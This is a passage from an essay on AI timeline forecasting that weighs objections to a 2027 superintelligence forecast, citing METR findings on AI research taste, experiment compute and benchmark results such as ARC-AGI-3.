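Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, suggests a different cause. METR had ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training as the main explanation, but a company also uses computing power to run experiments. If Anthropic's researchers had much more computing power for experiments, they could have made faster progress without much help from agents. Tadepalli adds that evidence of faster AI research is of little use in predicting whether AI systems will surpass experts in other fields, where data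 may be harder to collect.

These objections weaken the claim that progress will keep accelerating, but alone they don't make the forecast date much later. The straight-line method in the table assumes no further acceleration and still gives 2027. A sceptic who expects a much later date also has to argue that the current pace won't last, or that agents have further to go than the forecasters think.

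Headroom matters most for the second argument. In a typical run of the forecasters' main model that matches METR's estimate, AI systems already had the research taste of a median researcher by September 2026. That is hard to reconcile with METR's finding that none of the evaluations designed by AI models were useful to its staff, or with the InnovationEval result that agents recovered at best about a third of a published method's gain. If AI systems have worse taste than the forecasters assume, they will take longer to reach the same point at the same pace of progress.

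As ARC-AGI-3 shows, a count of zero is not enough on its own to justify expecting slow progress. A better reason is that reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the result quickly, while the value of a research direction may take months to become clear, and then only to people who know the field. If developers find an efficient way to train models on expert judgment of research directions, the remaining gap could close as suddenly as the one on ARC-AGI-3 did.
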